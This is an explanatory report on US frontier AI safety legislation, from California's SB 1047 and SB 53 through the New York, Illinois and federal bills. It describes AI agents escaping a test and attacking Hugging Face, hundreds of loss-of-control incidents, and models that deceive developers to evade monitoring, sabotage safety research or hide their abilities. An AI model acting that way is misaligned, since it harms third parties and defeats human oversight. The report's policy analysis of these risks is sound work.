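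SB 294 was an "intent bill", a statement of aims that lawmakers publish to collect comments and normally can't pass until they add full legal text. In addition to testing plans, it proposed that a state body review the plans and conduct audits, that developers be liable for foreseeable harm, and that cloud companies check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model.

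### SB 1047

In 2024, Wiener put these aims into a full bill, SB 1047, which he told KQED drew heavily on the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the later law.

Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a safety and security protocol that included protection against theft, reasonable measures to prevent critical harm, and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance.

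If a model caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, its developer could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model with $100 million of computing costs, the maximum would have been $10 million, then $30 million. The Attorney General could also have sought punitive damages or an injunction.

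Wiener defended the bill by telling NPR (2024) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had already committed to safety testing, and that "we're simply asking them to do the testing they've agreed to do." All four had indeed promised testing at the White House in 2023 and again in Seoul. But under their own frameworks, the companies set the standard and judged whether they had met it. None had agreed to SB 1047's terms, which would have let a court decide whether a model's risk was unreasonable and made the developer pay a penalty equal to a share of the model's training costs if it hurt someone.

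OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted the federal government to act instead. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any particular provision, according to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*. Anthropic was more favourable after Wiener amended the bill in August 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the amendments replaced a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one and removed a planned regulatory agency, although the final bill had a Board of Frontier Models within an existing agency. Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the possible harms to the industry, but it still worried about overly broad enforcement and extensive reporting duties.

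The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate gave final approval by 29 to 9 (Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Newsom vetoed it in September.

He gave two main reasons for the veto. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model and applied strict standards to large systems even when they performed basic functions. He accepted that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and that developers must adopt safety protocols, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

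The second objection makes sense for something like a program that screens loan applicants, where the harm depends on the use. It is weaker for weapons, because an ordinary chatbot could give the same dangerous advice as a specialised one. The first objection fairly describes the bill's limits, since training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. But a year later Newsom signed a law that uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. The scope barely changed between the two bills, so it can't explain why he vetoed one and signed the other. The bills differed much more in how much they required of the companies they covered.

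### The working group and the narrower bill

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group, which published its final report in June 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the report at length to show where SB 53 came from.

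The group wanted lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. Companies use much the same idea when they measure uplift. The group's main recommendation was transparency. As a warning, it cited cigarette companies, which knew from their own research that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. AI developers likewise know more about their models' risks than anybody else. The group also recommended that developers report serious incidents, and it emphasised independent evaluation.

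The experts noticed a gap in whistleblower protections, most of which apply to employees who report that their employer has broken the law. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law, so an employee who reports it may have no protection. SB 53 partly closes this gap by making it illegal for a large developer to breach its framework.

Wiener presented SB 53 as a way of putting the report into effect, but the bill departed from it in two important ways. The group had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size because small companies can build powerful models, and it cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. SB 53 has such a threshold, which lawmakers raised from $100 million to $500 million in annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill also required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own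 safety protocols. The audits would have begun only in 2030, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said would give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Lawmakers then removed the requirement, and Illinois took up outside audits in 2026.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models over 10²⁶ FLOP that cost over $100 million to train | Models over 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties apply only to developers with revenue over $500 million |
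| Release | Forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk | No state standard; the developer must follow its own framework |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the whole system down | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

Several industry groups still opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it further. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted companies to have 60 days to correct a violation before the state could penalize them, and called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also quoted the working group's warning about size thresholds, though that argument could work against them because the obvious remedy would be to cover more companies.

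Anthropic supported the bill. In its letter, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy, named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches, and wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" they all already followed. It also warned that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. This gave a company with a framework good reason to want a legal minimum, and SB 53 would add little burden for such a company because it already followed the practices.

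The Senate approved the final text 29 to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. In his signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he called the law a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal law.

### What SB 53 requires

In the opening findings of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers acknowledged that the bill's central idea, the frontier AI framework, came from the industry. They wrote that the major developers had already voluntarily made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

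The law covers a model if its training, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European Union's threshold. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only large developers have to publish a framework.

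The framework addresses "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes the control of its developer or user. These thresholds are far lower than those in Anthropic's 2023 policy and OpenAI's 2025 framework, which both addressed thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company that reused its old definition in its legal framework would therefore leave out much of what the law covers.

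The law excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same one. Anthropic had made the same distinction in 2023.

A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, and most of them have a clear precedent in the voluntary documents.

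| Topic | Earlier example |
|---|---|
| Using national and international standards and industry best practices | Simeon Campos's 2023 argument for following the ISO 31000 risk standard |
| Defining thresholds for dangerous abilities and assessing models against them | ARC Evals' "limits" (2023) |
| Applying safeguards based on those assessments | ARC Evals' "protections" (2023) |
| Reviewing the assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | OpenAI's limits on release by score (2023) |
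| Using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards | The Seoul commitments (2024) |
| Updating the framework | Anthropic's rules for changing its policy (2023) |
| Protecting unreleased model weights | The White House commitments (2023) |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | The EU Code of Practice (July 2025) |
| Making sure that staff carry all this out | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (2023) |
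| Managing risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight | Google DeepMind's thresholds for deceptive alignment (February 2025) |

The wording "how the developer approaches" means that a company has to describe its thresholds, but the state does not decide where they should be or which safeguards would be enough. Unlike the EU Code, the law does not require a developer to justify why the remaining risk is acceptable.

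SB 53 gets its force from the duty to "implement" and "comply with" the framework. Before 2026, a company that broke its own policy risked only embarrassment. Now the Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Nobody else can sue over a broken framework (National Law Review, *Client Alert*, 2026). The maximum is small for large developers. One violation in California could cost a company with $20 billion in revenue 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU could fine the same company up to 3%.

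The duty also has the side effect of giving companies a reason to write vaguely, and the law offers no reward for being exact. It is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to block 95% of dangerous requests than a promise to have "appropriate" safeguards. xAI's removal of its numerical deployment limits in June 2026 fits this pattern, though the company was also adapting its text to the European Code.

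#### Reports and incidents

A large developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outsiders' involvement, and what else the company did to follow its framework. A system card that contains this information is enough. The definition of release has no exception for products labelled experimental. If the law had been in force in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was over the compute threshold, Google would probably have broken the law by offering the model to the public weeks before publishing its model card.

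Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The statute lists four kinds:

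- someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights without permission, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

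Lawmakers had narrowed several of these categories during 2025 to cover only incidents that caused harm. As a result, a model could break out of a test and attack another company, as happened within a year, without necessarily triggering a report.

#### Whistleblowers

SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a covered employee who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior that the company has violated the act or is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about each report. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal or other penalty, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

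"Covered employee," however, means only someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw a dangerous test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Lawmakers also removed contractors, who include many red-teamers, from the definition.

### What happens when a company raises a threshold

Suppose a developer's framework requires classifiers and stronger security for any model that can give someone with an undergraduate science degree significant help with a known biological weapon. The developer's next model appears to reach this threshold. On 1 March, the developer raises the threshold to cover only models that can guide such a person through the whole process without any other help. On 2 March, it releases the model without the classifiers.

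By 2 March, the company must publish the transparency report, with a summary of the biological tests and their results. By 31 March, 30 days after the change, it must publish the new framework and a justification. It may redact details that would endanger public safety if published. If it does, it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

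The company can still raise the threshold or release the model. It does not need an official's approval for the change or have to notify one in advance, and the law sets no standard for the justification. The company could say that its competitors had already released similar models, as long as that was true. OpenAI made a comparable change to its Critical threshold for biological weapons in April 2025.

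The company in the example would break the law if it released the model in February, while the old threshold still applied and the classifiers were missing. It would also break the law if it claimed that the tests had found no significant help when they had. Because the law allows 30 days to publish a change, the public could read only the old framework for most of March, when the company was no longer following it. The Attorney General could argue that the published text bound the company until it published another, and no court has settled the point. In its stricter 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect.

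This kind of disclosure still has some value. In the example, outsiders would have the test results, both thresholds and the company's reasons, so they could see that the company had moved the threshold just as a model reached it. SB 53 relies on somebody caring enough about that to impose consequences on the company.

### The first year

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. xAI had rewritten its framework to comply, while Anthropic and OpenAI each have a compliance document separate from their original framework. A company with two documents may argue that only the compliance document is binding. The statute's definition of a framework, "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", looks broad enough to cover both.

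#### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*). It was the company's first model to count as High for cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards to stop such a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

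*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was "confident" that it had complied. OpenAI read its framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combines High cyber abilities with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests or in the judgement of the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the new model's safety report. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

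Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already achieved the world's best results on tests of autonomous work, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

OpenAI's weakest point is how it treated its own uncertainty. In 2025 it applied stronger safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence of dangerous biological abilities, but it left the safeguards out for GPT-5.3-Codex when it had no definitive test for autonomy. The framework's ambiguity also helps OpenAI less than it might seem, because SB 53 excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. A court would still have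 to decide what the framework meant, and OpenAI's reading might be right.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires companies only to choose a safety plan, be honest about it and follow it. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

#### California sues OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta began preparing to enforce the state's new AI laws in late 2025, when he announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *Client Alert* (2025). His first major case against a frontier developer arose from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. He opened a formal investigation in September and issued a subpoena at the end of that month. The subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company,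 according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the developer on 16 November.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its precautions. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, and that by its own account it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's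 *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are incidents the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the state was singling out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

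The state's two claims rest on older, more general laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. That choice makes practical sense because SB 53 provides only a fine when a company breaks its framework, whereas the older laws let the state ask a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Such an order is clearly a larger threat than the fines, which are small, at $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, though it might count differently, for example by each misleading statement.

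The incident also fits SB 53's reporting rules badly. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had used deception to get around its controls in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe, which is debatable. Outsiders can't find out whether it filed a report, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Under the EU Code, companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the regulator within five days.

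Four advocacy groups sued four days before the state did. Private parties can't enforce a framework under SB 53, so the groups, like the state, sued under the Unfair Competition Law, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). According to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX AI companies, and want the court to halt further development.

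#### Pressure to strengthen the law

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in the summer of 2026 to make SB 53 stricter. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a company's internal controls. The conduct it described closely matches what had gone wrong at Hugging Face. The changes would also bind OpenAI's competitors to precautions that OpenAI was already taking by then, much as SB 53 had bound Anthropic's competitors to precautions that Anthropic was already taking.

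By October, Newsom had signed two more bills to strengthen safeguards on AI systems and an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model.

The main threat to SB 53 comes from the federal government. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In September 2026, Bonta and attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress asking for immediate federal regulation of large AI models and their developers.

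## New York, Illinois and Washington

New York and Illinois have followed California in requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and keep to it, and Illinois will also require outside audits. Congress has considered similar national rules but has passed none, largely because its members disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. That version was closer to SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom had vetoed. It would have applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, and would have barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1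 billion in damage. Fines would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for each later one.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The amendments, which followed in early 2026, took much of their wording from SB 53. They removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, limited the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

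The two governors therefore accepted similar laws, under which developers write their own rules and must follow them. Neither accepted a law that would let a court decide a model was too dangerous to release. New York's law still differs from California's in two ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act takes effect in January 2027, according to a survey of the American rules by Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

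### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as substantially modelled on the California and New York laws. It is also the first state law to make large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

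| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended in 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

Under the audit requirement, which California's legislators had removed from SB 53, an auditor checks the company's claims. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with earlier laws, which rely on developers' own documents and self-reported compliance. In the dispute over whether OpenAI had left required safeguards out of GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, the Midas Project had only the company's public documents as evidence. An auditor could look at internal test results and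 ask who had decided that the safeguards were unnecessary, and when.

However, a compliance audit does not establish that the framework is good. If a developer raises a capability threshold and then releases a model that would have crossed the old one, an auditor can truthfully report that the developer followed its rules. It is also hard for an auditor to show that a company broke a vague promise, and SB 53 already gave companies a reason to write vague ones.

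The three laws may already work as a national standard in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and notes that developers will offer the same models in those states as everywhere else. Connecticut passed a narrower law in 2026 on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a similar bill, HB 286, that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia has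 since won a Senate seat and plans to reintroduce the legislation.

### The federal order that lasted fifteen months

The federal government had a reporting rule before any state did. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training run, how they protected the weights, and the results of their red-team tests. They did not have to publish any of this or meet a safety standard.

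President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Its compute threshold remained in use because SB 1047 had borrowed it and SB 53 kept it. Governing by executive order has the weakness that a president can revoke a predecessor's order without asking Congress.

Trump's administration has mostly preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026, he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The auditor is an improvement on the White House commitments of July 2023, which did not specify who would check the companies. But the accord is voluntary, so a company would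 face no legal penalty for breaking it by dismissing its auditor.

### Attempts to override the states

The administration and its allies in Congress have also tried to stop states from making their own rules. When a valid federal law occupies a subject, it displaces state law, which lawyers call preemption.

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025).

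Trump then acted without Congress, through an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that federal rules already displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

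The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's moves was a statute. EPIC's objection is serious because an agency can displace state law only with authority from Congress. The administration's threats may still influence states without a court ruling, as the White House letter to Utah suggests.

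### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in Congress would override state AI laws, as opponents of those laws want, in exchange for the stricter federal rules that their supporters want. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it. Their discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Industry, civil society and labour groups objected to the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

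It would sort developers into tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below:

- Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also register with the government, publish and follow a framework, and pay for a yearly compliance audit.
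- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a licensed outside evaluator.

Because the federal bill counts spending, it covers start-ups that SB 53 largely misses. A company that spends $400 million a year on AI and earns $100 million a year would count as large under the federal bill after three years, but it would fall below California's $500 million revenue threshold.

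The bill is stricter than SB 53 in other ways. An official in the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, whereas California lets each company decide its own thresholds. Companies would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face. Companies could be fined up to $1 million for each day a violation continues.

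The licensed evaluator would also judge whether the framework is good enough, which an Illinois auditor need not do. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is closer to the explicit limit on risk that Simeon Campos wanted in 2023 than anything in the state laws, but it could still permit large risks. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $50 billion (0.05 × $1 trillion), so an evaluator who only compared the two figures would approve it. The people who bear the risk may also receive little of the benefit.

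Evaluators would have to be independent of the industry, and could lose their licence if models they had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards. But people injured by a model could sue its evaluator only for wilful misconduct. This limit on liability may persuade firms to enter a new and risky business, but it would also remove a strong reason to be careful.

### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

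Anthropic released its own proposal on 10 June 2026. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic also called for independent evaluation, fines tied to worldwide revenue, and government power to block dangerous releases.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) supports letting federal law override state law only in the functions that the federal law takes over, and says that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate." The company used "strong" to mean at least as strong as its own proposal (The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*).

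In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately showing lawmakers a draft bill. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, a company spokesperson said the draft represented the June proposals. The table gives the draft's terms as described in Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

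| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models over 10²⁶ operations; more duties for developers that spend more | Models over 10²⁵ FLOP from developers with high AI revenue or research spending | Largest developers; exact limits not reported |
| Outside evaluators | Yearly auditor for large developers; licensed evaluator for the largest | Independent experts review models and the company's own assessments | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department; companies may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
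| Who can halt a model | Commerce Secretary, with court review afterwards | Government, with court review | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Harm that justifies a halt | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Unacceptable catastrophic risk | Same figures as the FRONTIER Act, also imminent |
| Source of that harm | CBRN or cyber weapons, serious crimes committed without human oversight, or loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, or automated research | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, or loss of control |
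| State law | Overrides it on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | Override only if the federal law is strong enough | Overrides some laws on the same three subjects |

The halts differ most in who decides and how quickly. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order, without notice in an urgent case, and it would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days and get a decision within another 30, with the burden of proof on the government. Unless the developer raised a constitutional claim, no court could intervene until the Secretary issued a final order, so a model could stay suspended for 45 days without judicial review. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding.

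Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a judge first. This would better protect a developer from a mistaken or political order, but it could delay action in an emergency.

Both proposals would also bar the rest of the federal government from halting a model over such risks by any other means. Anthropic has a direct interest in that provision, because the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, Reuters reported.

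Neither power would replace an if-then commitment, which calls for safeguards before anyone has tried to misuse a model. A government lawyer would have to show that catastrophe was imminent, which is hard when a model could help someone build a weapon but there is no known plot to build one.

### Three positions on a federal law

Supporters of federal preemption of state AI laws point out that a developer builds one model for the whole country. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, warns that states may define AI products differently and that compliance costs fall hardest on small businesses. The association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though that figure depends on the association's assumptions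 about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

Those arguments apply better to rules on hiring software or chatbots than to frontier safety, where three similar laws place their main duties on a few very large companies. The stronger argument for a federal law is that the federal government can do things no state can, such as license evaluators nationally and halt a model everywhere at once. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

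Those who want stricter rules fear that Congress will set a weak standard and prevent anyone from improving it. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the override in the June draft. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no end date, and Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Outside audits became law because Illinois was free to go further than California, and the federal bill would end that freedom in the three subjects it covers. It would leave general laws in place, so California could probably still bring a suit like the one it filed against OpenAI in November.

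This group also doubts that private evaluators are ready. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no independent market for evaluation exists yet, so the government should evaluate first and gradually hand the work over to approved firms. The paper would allow only narrow preemption, and only by a law that met its minimum conditions. Schruers, on the other side of the debate, argues that lawmakers have to decide what an audit measures before they can require one.

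Some also suspect that the leading companies are writing the rules for themselves. Critics of responsible scaling called it regulatory capture in 2023, and there is more evidence for that charge now. OpenAI published a federal blueprint on 2 June 2026 that would turn the California, New York and Illinois laws into national rules, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Anthropic went further and drafted a bill. A company that helps write the law can choose duties it already meets and limit the powers that would hurt it most. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, but he also called it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

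Capture usually means that large firms use rules to burden small rivals, but these proposals exempt small firms. Anthropic's June framework would also have set a training compute threshold one-tenth of SB 53's. The halt provision is better evidence of capture. In June, Anthropic listed automated research among the catastrophic risks it wanted governments to address, but according to press reports, the October draft does not include it among the grounds for a halt. The full draft was still private in November, so outsiders could not check what else had changed.

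### Where the federal bills stand

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but neither chamber has passed it.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Trahan is now rewriting the bill. On 19 November she released an outline under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force, known as floor preemption. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. A federal floor would meet the states' main objection, but it would give up most of what the industry wanted from the bill, since companies could still face different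 rules in different states.

Two other bills take very different approaches. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, and it remains in committee. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but only if a company offers the system to others and the incident occurs outside structured testing. It would therefore not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a test of an unreleased model (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists.

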